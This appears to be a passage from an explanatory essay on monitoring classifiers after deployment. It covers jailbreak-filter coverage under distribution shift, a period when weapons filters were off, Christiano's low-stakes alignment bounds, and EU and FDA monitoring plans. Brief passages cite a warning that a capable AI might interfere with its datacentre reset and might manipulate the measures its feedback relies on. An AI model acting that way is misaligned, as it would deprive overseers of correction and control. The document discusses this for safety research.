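Only DeBERTa recovered much of its lost coverage. For the other three, the extra classifier could tell old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old example was rated equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight. This left the cut-off almost unchanged. Leong then compressed each prompt's representation from several thousand numbers to 32 before calculating the weights. On the public jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression restored coverage for the other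 shifts.

Higher coverage also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A prediction set with both labels always contains the correct one, and Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained, so some of the recovery may be cases that the filter would send to a person. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the shift broke the assumption behind the weights. Labels for 100 of the new prompts would have revealed Llama Guard's collapse at once, because most prompts in the shifted stream were harmful, unlike in live traffic.

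### Reading other people's conversations

People discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers with chatbots, and many would object to a stranger reading what they wrote. Because misuse is rare, staff who read every exchange flagged by the 0.1 percent filter above would read about 100 innocent ones for each dangerous one. In a random audit, they would read about 100,000. Reviewing flagged exchanges would also intrude more on biologists, chemists and patients, who are more likely to set off the filter.

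One reply is that software can do most of the reading. Anthropic took this approach after it discovered that its weapons filters had been off for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen the users' side of all 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

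Human readers saw very few people's conversations, but the conclusion depends on how much misuse the screening model missed. Reading a random sample of the other transcripts would hardly have helped, because finding no misuse in 300 exchanges would only have put the misuse rate below about 1 percent, or 1.3 million exchanges. A better check is to plant conversations written by testers and count how many the model flags. This gives a miss rate for known kinds of misuse without exposing any user's conversations. The attack exercises could have provided this rate, but The Next Web doesn't report how many of them the model missed.

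Companies can also rely on users who want human review. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* asks customers to report requests that the filter wrongly blocked. Banned users can appeal, and Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans. Users consent to this review, but the labels it produces cover only false positives that someone reported or appealed.

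Investigators can read the conversations of accounts they already suspect, an intrusion that is easier to justify than reading conversations at random. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Such cases provide real examples for retraining but, like a queue of flagged items, can't be used to estimate a classifier's miss rate.

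A small random audit is worth the loss of privacy if reviewers can learn what they need from it. Reading a few hundred flagged exchanges, with names removed and access limited to a few people, would show which harmless requests the filter blocks. Removing names doesn't fully protect someone whose story is recognisable, so a company should ask for consent where it can. Reading millions of private conversations to estimate the miss rate would be much harder to defend, especially when planted tests can partly measure it.

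Some serious failures can be detected without human reading. In the contractor case, a software setting had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. A program could have sampled 300 exchanges a day from all of Anthropic's traffic and checked whether each had a filter score. If 1 percent of exchanges were unfiltered, it would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day. The sample would have had to include the contractors' platforms, which the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered as a source of risk.

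The program would also have to check that the classifier is returning scores. Leong used three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as safety filters and limited each to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. The models used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. Software that treated an empty response as "safe" would have let all 100 through.

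## Christiano's argument about low-stakes decisions

Labelling and retraining can correct a spam filter and a weapons filter in much the same way, but only after each has made some mistakes. Those mistakes hardly matter for the spam filter but could be serious for the weapons filter. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher at the Alignment Research Center, described this difference in general terms in a 2021 post called *Low-stakes alignment*. The post is about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, but the argument applies to any classifier that its operator keeps retraining.

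Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the population shifts, the system may do badly for a while. Retraining on the new inputs then restores its performance, and the total harm is small because no decision made in the meantime mattered much. The operator doesn't have to predict what kind of shift will come.

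The low-stakes condition describes the world in which the system works and assumes nothing about the algorithm. Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that this was a reason to prefer it, because researchers who assume that part of an algorithm will work well often end up pushing most of the difficulty into that part.

### Fourteen days of extra errors

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 decisions a day and a shift raises its error rate from 2 to 10 percent, adding 80 errors a day. If the operator needs 14 days to notice the shift, label new cases and install a retrained version, the shift causes 80 × 14 = 1,120 extra errors. The table compares a use in which each error costs £3 with one in which 1 error in 1,000 kills somebody.

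| Time to correction | Extra errors | Cost at £3 each | Chance of at least one extra death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,120 | £3,360 | 67% |
| 7 days | 560 | £1,680 | 43% |
| 1 day | 80 | £240 | 8% |
| 3 hours | 10 | £30 | 1% |

Better decisions later can recover the money lost in the first use, but they can't reverse the deaths in the second. If retraining lowers the error rate in the first use to 1 percent, the classifier makes 10 fewer errors a day than it did before the shift, and the savings cover the loss after 112 days.

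Faster correction helps in the second use, but doesn't make it acceptable to leave these decisions to the classifier alone. Even without a shift, an error rate of 2 percent means 7,300 errors and about seven deaths a year, and a random audit would show a steady 2 percent throughout.

### The bound and its symbols

Christiano's formal version compares the system with an ideal one that always decides as people would want. The goal is for the total loss to grow no faster than

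ρk√T

apart from a constant factor. T is the number of decisions. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the most harm a single decision can do, which Christiano defines with some care. Let U(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives output y now and decides correctly ever after. Then ρ is the largest possible gap between U(y) for one output and for another, so it includes consequences that appear years later.

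This definition lets the losses from separate decisions add up. With three decisions, for example, we start from the value of getting all three right. Replacing the first with what the system actually did lowers that value by at most ρ. Replacing the second and then the third gives the value of what actually happened. The total loss is the sum of the three drops, so it remains to show that retraining makes the drops smaller over time.

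The square root comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while in use. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines regret as a decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. An online regret bound limits this difference even if an adversary picks the inputs. If regret after T decisions is √T, it is 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The losses must have a maximum, because otherwise the first could be so much larger than the rest that the system would never recover from it.

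One of Hazan's examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. After each label, the filter moves its weights a small step in the direction that would have lowered its loss on that message. The proof needs the loss to be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. (A plain count of errors isn't convex, so the filter uses a smoother measure of how wrong its score was.) For steps of size η, the standard result is

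regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and G is the steepest slope of the loss. With small steps, the filter takes a long time to leave a bad starting point, which makes the first term large. With large steps, it overreacts to every message, which makes the second term large. The best compromise, η = D/(G√T), gives a regret of at most DG√T.

Such a bound is a poor forecast of actual losses. If each fortnight in the example counts as one step of 14,000 decisions, a year has 26 steps. Even with a constant factor of 1, the bound is then 14,000 × √26, or about 71,000 errors, which is about a fifth of the year's decisions. The shift in the example caused only 1,120 extra errors.

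### When the target keeps moving

Ordinary regret also compares the system with one fixed choice, which may itself do badly if the population keeps changing. *Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation* (2020) explains that this comparison isn't appropriate for a system meant to track changes. Researchers use dynamic regret instead, which compares the system with a sequence of choices that can change at every step. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) proves that the best possible bound grows like

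√(T(1 + P))

where P is the total distance that the comparison choices move. If they move once and then stay put, the average loss still shrinks towards zero. If they move by the same amount at every step, P grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound.

In the example, a single shift causes extra errors in 0.3 percent of decisions over one year and 0.03 percent over ten. A similar shift every month would cause extra errors in 3.7 percent of decisions for as long as the shifts continued. Spam and card fraud are closer to the monthly case because spammers and fraudsters keep adapting. The loss from each shift is still temporary, but new shifts keep causing more. When the stakes are low, these continuing losses may be acceptable.

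Christiano considered the moving target a minor difficulty, because similar methods give bounds for it and a comparison with the most capable model at the end of training would also work. One reader of the post replied that a bound means little unless some model available to the learner could handle all the inputs it might receive. Otherwise the system could match the best available model and still do badly after a shift.

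### Neural networks

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expected something similar to hold anyway. If training can't find the best possible network, that limits the ideal system as well as the real one, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. Christiano also thought the experiments known at the time were broadly consistent with the theory, and was prepared to revise that view if new evidence went against it.

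Some later evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which describes networks trained on one pair of image categories after another, for example cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. The pairs hadn't become harder, so the networks had lost some of their ability to learn.

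These tests are harsher than ordinary retraining because they replace the whole task each time. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested whether the abruptness was the cause. They assigned random labels to images of digits and drew new labels for every task. A small network fell from perfect accuracy on its training data to random guessing after 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Christiano's expectation therefore looks safer for slow drift than for sudden changes such as a pandemic or a new jailbreak.

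The damage is also avoidable. Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning for thousands of tasks by penalising large weights, or by resetting a few little-used units at every step. The most common practice, according to Dohare and colleagues, is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Retraining from scratch takes longer and can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, so it may increase k.

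### Errors that cannot be made good

An error is reversible if someone can undo its harm or make up for it later, as when a shop refunds a payment. Low-stakes settings can include irreversible errors as long as they are small, such as a minute lost looking for an email in the spam folder. The argument fails when a single irreversible error is large.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. If each unit of regret were a death, a system with a regret of √T over T decisions could cause 1,000 deaths in a million decisions and still meet the usual standard, because its average regret per decision falls as T grows. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total chance of catastrophe,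 beyond the chance under a human supervisor, to approach zero. This is much stricter, since even a system that is 99.9 percent safe on each decision has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 decisions.

Trial and error can't meet that standard. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the system can't tell which is which without trying one. Some definitions of regret would count a system that chose Hell as a success, because it does as well as possible from then on. Christiano's definition avoids this by counting the whole lasting loss against the decision that caused it.

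In both papers, the system can ask a supervisor before it acts in an unfamiliar situation. In the worst case, a system that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the supervisor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the added risk and the rate of questions can both fall towards zero. For a classifier, this would mean sending unfamiliar inputs to a person before anyone acts on the output, whereas in an audit, people review outputs afterwards. The proofs assume that an action the supervisor chose in one case is nearly as good in similar cases, which may not hold under concept drift.

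Christiano accepts that low-stakes decisions are only part of the alignment problem and treats handling catastrophes as the other part. In the interview with Filan, he described a system that works well except that once in a quadrillion decisions it starts trying to kill everyone. No average over its decisions would reveal the danger. The failure can occur even if the population doesn't shift, because an event too rare to appear in training will eventually occur if the system runs long enough.

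### Feedback that repeats the mistake

Retraining also has to teach the right lesson. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that an AI research assistant would be safe inside an AI company. It relies on low stakes and continued retraining, but allows for errors that the feedback doesn't remove. The loss then grows like

ρk√T + ρε′T

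where ε′ is the share of decisions that stay wrong even when training has gone well. The second part grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions, so it never averages out.

Suppose reviewers share the classifier's mistake on 0.5 percent of decisions, as with the well-forged messages that an audit misses. At 1,000 decisions a day, this is 1,825 errors a year, more than the 14-day shift caused, and retraining on the labels teaches the classifier to repeat them. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out over the course of training, so they are concerned about systematic ones. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of their argument to secure.

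Waiting for the outcome can improve the feedback, but it makes k larger. Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes an email to its user's friend. The user can judge the email before it goes out, after the friend replies, or three years later by the state of the friendship. The later judgements depend less on the user's foresight, but they leave more room for the system to manipulate whatever the user measures. A system that learned only from the state of the friendship would go three years without correction.

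One later reader of Christiano's post thought methods had improved enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, but Buhl and colleagues say their own argument is not strong with current techniques. Pinterest's reviewers and the sepsis researchers discussed earlier struggled to get reliable labels for much simpler decisions, which is another reason for caution.

### Small harms and rising stakes

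Small errors can also add up to serious harm. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the steps. A spam filter could cause similar harm on a smaller scale if it began to hide the invoices one firm sends. Each missing invoice would only delay a payment, but if most of the firm's customers used the filter, the firm could run out of money. Under Christiano's definition, the decision to hide the invoice that bankrupts the firm has a large ρ, so this was never a low-stakes setting, though an operator who looked at the harm from a typical error would have missed that.

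Buhl and colleagues deal with accumulation by estimating how many bad actions would cause a disaster. If it takes at least five in a run of 100 actions, and errors are independent, about 0.3 percent of runs reach that number at an error rate of 1 percent, compared with 98 percent at an error rate of 10 percent. A shift that raises the error rate can therefore make a disaster likely even if no single action becomes more harmful. They would wipe the assistant's datacentre between runs to stop errors from building up, but warn that a capable system might interfere with the reset. They also acknowledge that slightly misleading results could do harm over a long period even if none were false.

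Stakes can rise after launch too. Continued training may make a system more capable, and Buhl and colleagues note that the system might then need fewer bad actions to do serious harm. More simply, people may find new uses for the same output. If a hospital at first showed a risk score to doctors and later let it trigger treatment orders automatically, ρ would rise immediately, even though the model, its patients and its error rate had stayed the same.

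## Monitoring plans under the EU AI Act and at the US medical-device regulator

A written monitoring plan makes it easier to notice when a classifier's errors start to do more harm, as they would in the hospital with automatic treatment orders. Before launch, the people responsible for a classifier write down its purpose, how it could go wrong, how staff will check it and what they will do about the results. A good plan lists the classifier's failure modes (the specific ways it can go wrong), each with its cause and its effect on people. It also records how much harm an error does in that use and whether anyone can undo it.

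The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both ask some developers for monitoring plans. Neither has a general rule requiring anyone to keep labelling a random sample of live outputs.

### What Article 72 asks for

The EU's AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, who are mostly the companies that develop them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas covered, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. Most of the classifiers described so far fall outside that list, though a sepsis alert is much more likely to be covered. The list omits spam filters and moderation on social platforms, and its entry on credit scoring exempts financial fraud detection.

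Article 72 requires these providers to run "post-market monitoring" once a product is on sale or in use. The current wording, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires them to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and it must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical file. Makers of medical devices can include all this in the monitoring plans that other EU laws already require, as long as the protection is equivalent.

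The article does not mention failure modes, error thresholds, sample sizes or labels, so a provider might try to comply with only complaints and some input-drift charts. That would be hard to defend, because the Act requires high-risk systems to stay appropriately accurate, and Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free method can estimate accuracy under every possible shift.

Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring providers to describe failure modes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Annex IV, the technical file must describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and sources of risk, state the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. The annex also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These entries mostly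 describe the system as its provider tested it, so they could remain unchanged long after the population had shifted.

Providers often can't get fresh labels alone. A company that sells a recruitment classifier, for example, doesn't see how well its customers' hires perform. Under Article 72, the data "may" come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, and a separate article requires deployers to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. A provider could use those instructions to request labels, for example by asking each customer to review 400 randomly chosen outputs a month. Putting the same request in the contract would be wise.

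### A later start and no binding template

Hardly any provider has to act on this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay if the standards are late again.

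The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have formally applied since August 2026. This makes little practical difference, because the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk and which requirements they must be monitored against.

The Omnibus also dropped the original Act's requirement that the European Commission set a binding template for the plan, including a list of elements for every plan. The Commission now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The European Union argues that this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the change under administrative relief.

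The flexibility has some merit, since a credit model and a sepsis alert need different samples, reviewers and waiting times. But it also allows a plan with no thresholds. A short list of compulsory elements would have let providers choose the numbers while making it obvious when a plan had none.

The rule for older systems leaves a larger gap. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A shift in the population isn't a design change, so a private company could launch a recruitment classifier in mid-2027 and leave its design unchanged for ten years, while the jobs and applicants changed, without needing a monitoring plan under Article 72.

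### The FDA's plans for changes

The FDA's best-developed rules cover changes to a device rather than monitoring. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission to make a significant change to a medical device, so retraining a classifier whenever the patient population changes could be very slow. In 2022 Congress provided for a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

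The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how one change could affect another.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain a sepsis alert for each new hospital. The protocol would set out which patients' records to use, how to decide whether each patient had sepsis, and what sensitivity and precision the new version has to reach. The manufacturer commits to this labelling method and these thresholds in the plan before seeing the results. If the new version falls short, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

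These plans are voluntary, however, and they cover changes that the manufacturer makes to the device. A manufacturer that never retrains its model doesn't need one, even if the patients have changed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but when an alert fails to sound, staff may notice only that the patient got worse and not suspect the software. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices, but it decides this one product at a time.

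The FDA has been working on how to monitor devices between changes. Its draft guidance from January 2025 describes what a performance monitoring plan could contain when a manufacturer relies on monitoring to control a risk. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics people track, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond. It said the questions were not new requirements.

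| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a plan | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Device manufacturers that choose to use one |
| Failure modes | Foreseeable risks and unintended outcomes, in the technical file | Risks of the planned changes |
| Thresholds | Left to the provider | Pass marks for each planned change |
| Fresh labels | Left to the provider | Labelled test data for each planned change |

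The FDA is stricter about thresholds and labels, but only for manufacturers that opt in. The EU's rule will cover many more classifiers, but it lets the provider decide what monitoring is sufficient.

### No standard method to copy

A developer facing this much choice might look for an accepted method, and NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, examines what exists. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33, 26 and 157 people. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring, including checks on whether the system still works as intended, whether it is secure and whether it complies with the law. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report catalogues the problems that experts raised but doesn't show how common each one is. It concentrates on generative AI, though most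 of the problems apply to classifiers too.

Participants knew of no trusted common guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Monitoring is difficult partly because it depends on the use case. Teams calculate their metrics differently, which makes it hard to build shared tools. Participants were unsure how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and what should happen next. One didn't know what people were supposed to do about an anomaly, another asked who was responsible for fixing incidents, and a third asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

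NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists some of these as open questions, including how often to monitor, whether the frequency should depend on the level of risk, and how to combine automated and human checks. They may well stay open in general, but someone who knows a classifier's traffic and the harm its errors cause can usually answer them for that classifier.

Little research covers the human part of monitoring. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 sources, including 36 from outside the formal literature, such as company websites and tool documentation. Bringing human feedback into monitoring was a goal in only 4 of them. Monitoring without labels was a goal in another 6, and monitoring with few labels in 2.

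These counts overstate the neglect of scarce labels, because they include only stated goals and the review left out papers about large language models and papers that only present a way to detect drift. Nearly half of the sources need no true labels, whatever their stated goal. Researchers have therefore done much more to avoid labelling than to organise it. Thirteen sources named manual effort as a limitation of their approach, and Naveed and colleagues observe that these sources assume expert labels are always correct. Only about 13 percent of the sources evaluated their work in industry, where real reviewers would test such assumptions.

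### One classifier with two uses

A hypothetical charity runs an online forum for people with depression, who post 40,000 messages a month. Its classifier flags messages that mention self-harm or thoughts of it. The charity uses the flags to track how common such messages are each month and to pass each flagged message to a counsellor, who offers the writer help.

Reviewers label 400 random messages, with these results:

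| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: self-harm | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Label: no self-harm | 12 | 308 | 320 |

A random sample of 400 messages can help track the trend because it estimates any proportion to within 5 points. Here the labels alone give 20 percent, plus or minus 3.9 points. The charity can narrow that margin by combining the labels with the classifier's output for the whole month. In the sample, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 messages and missed 8, so it overcounted by 4 in 400, or 1 point. If it flagged 21 percent of the month's messages, the corrected figure is 20 percent, plus or minus 2.2 points. With that margin, the charity would usually notice a rise of 5 points between two months.

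The same 400 labels are alarming when the classifier is used for routing. Wrong flags and misses partly cancel in the count, but a needless call to one person doesn't help another whose message nobody saw. The classifier missed 8 of the 80 messages that mattered, which suggests about 800 misses a month. These misses make up 2.5 percent of unflagged messages.

The charity can use a lower threshold for routing than for counting, so that counsellors see more messages. Suppose 30 percent of messages now go to them, which leaves 28,000 unflagged. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these is a miss, reviewers must read about 3,000 unflagged messages and find no misses, by the rule for samples with no errors. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours. Even then, the classifier could be missing close to 28 messages a month.

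A sample with no misses is also hard to get. If the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, 3,000 messages will contain no miss only 22 percent of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. If reviewers find one miss, they can keep going and pass the classifier if they find no second miss in about 4,700 messages in total. This raises the chance of passing a classifier exactly at the limit from 5 to about 8 percent. The charity should decide in advance whether to accept that, because people will be tempted to explain a miss away after it is found.

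The reading can't wait until the end of the month either. A reviewer who finds a missed message has found somebody who may need help now, so the charity spreads the 3,000 over the month, at 100 a day, and reviewers read them soon after people post them. The full plan could look like this:

| Use | Failure mode and cause | Who is harmed | Sample and frequency | Tolerance | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
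| (a) | False trend: people discuss a television series about self-harm | People whose services lose money because of wrong figures | 400 random messages a month, flagged or not | Net error of 3 points | Head of research publishes the corrected figure, and suspends the classifier's count after two months over the limit |
| (a) | Undercount in one group: teenagers use new slang | Teenagers, whose need looks smaller than it is | 400 random messages from each age group every three months | Net error of 5 points in any group | Head of research withholds that group's trend until the classifier has been retrained |
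| (b) | Misses: people write indirectly or in new terms | Writers who get no offer of help | 100 random unflagged messages a day | 1 in 1,000 | Clinical lead has a counsellor contact the writer at once and extends the sample; after three misses in a month, switches off the classifier and has staff read every message |
| (b) | False flags: song lyrics or jokes look like a present danger | People who get unwanted contact, and others who wait longer | Counsellors' verdicts on all flagged messages, every week | 4 in 10 flags wrong | Clinical lead adds counsellors and orders retraining; raises the threshold only if misses stay within their limit |
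| (b) | Correct flags that reach nobody: a software fault or an empty night shift | Writers in danger | An automatic test message every hour | 15 minutes without a reply | Duty manager shows every user a helpline number, calls in staff and switches off routing until it works |
| Both | Something nobody has thought of | Not known in advance | Reviewers' notes, complaints and interviews with people who have left, every month | Any serious harm | Director decides within a day whether to switch off that use |

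The tolerances depend on how much harm an error does. The trend meets Christiano's low-stakes condition because the charity can correct a wrong figure the following month, so a monthly sample is enough. Routing doesn't meet the condition, because a single missed message could lead to a death, so it needs daily reading and a test message every hour.

The consequences of switching off the classifier also depend on its use. The charity loses only a chart if it stops tracking the trend, but if it stops routing messages, it no longer finds the great majority of people whom the classifier does catch, and they could be worse off than they were with a faulty classifier. When Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors were still looking after the patients. The forum has no such backup unless the charity creates one. Reading all 40,000 messages would take about 670 hours a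 month, or more than four full-time staff. The charity has to arrange for these staff before launch. A clinical lead with nobody to take over from the classifier will probably leave it running.

The people named in the last column need the authority to act without asking a colleague who would rather keep the system on. They also need deputies, since messages arrive at night and during holidays. It helps to add a rule that nobody may put the flags to a new use until the charity has revised the plan. Otherwise, somebody might use them to send ambulances when the classifier has only been tested for counting messages. That change could also alter the charity's legal position, because the AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its high-risk list includes dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients, but not counting forum messages.

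### Plans that nobody carries out

Critics can fairly object that such plans turn into paperwork. Several participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops had related worries. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Another described procedures so burdensome that a field study takes months to start, even when it is exempt from the rules on human-subjects research.

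Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. The forum's plan is open to this problem because reviewers may start to label doubtful messages as harmless if the clinical lead's job depends on finding no misses. The charity can check by mixing 50 messages known to mention self-harm into the month's sample. If reviewers recognise only 40 of them, they are catching about 80 percent of misses, and finding none in 3,000 messages supports a limit of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. Someone from outside the charity could also label part of the sample again.

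Inspectors can more easily tell when a monitoring plan exists only on paper if it contains numbers. They can ask how many of the 3,000 messages reviewers read last month, on which days, how many misses they found and what the clinical lead did about each one. They cannot ask such specific questions about a plan that only promises to "monitor performance regularly". This is the main reason to regret the loss of a binding template in the EU, although a template alone would not have ensured that reviewers read the messages.

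### Failures that are not on the list

The AI Act allows for failures that providers can't list in advance. Its article on risk management, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks first, and then to evaluate other risks that post-market monitoring reveals.

The forum's daily sample can catch failures that aren't on the list. If an unforeseen problem causes misses in 1 in 1,000 unflagged messages, a month's sample of 3,000 would very probably include at least one, whereas a sample of 400 would have only a 33 percent chance. Reviewers should therefore record why they think the classifier failed as well as marking the error. If three misses in a month all involve the same unfamiliar expression, the charity has found a new failure mode and can add a row for it.

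Labelling misses some failures because they leave no messages to label. If people learn that certain words bring a call from a counsellor, those who dread the call may stop posting. The classifier may even seem to improve once their messages disappear from the sample. The charity would have to detect this by tracking how many people leave and asking some of them why. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those reports would reveal other failures, but only after someone has been badly hurt. The charity can depend less on the classifier by showing the helpline number next to every message box, where people will see it whether or not their messages are flagged.
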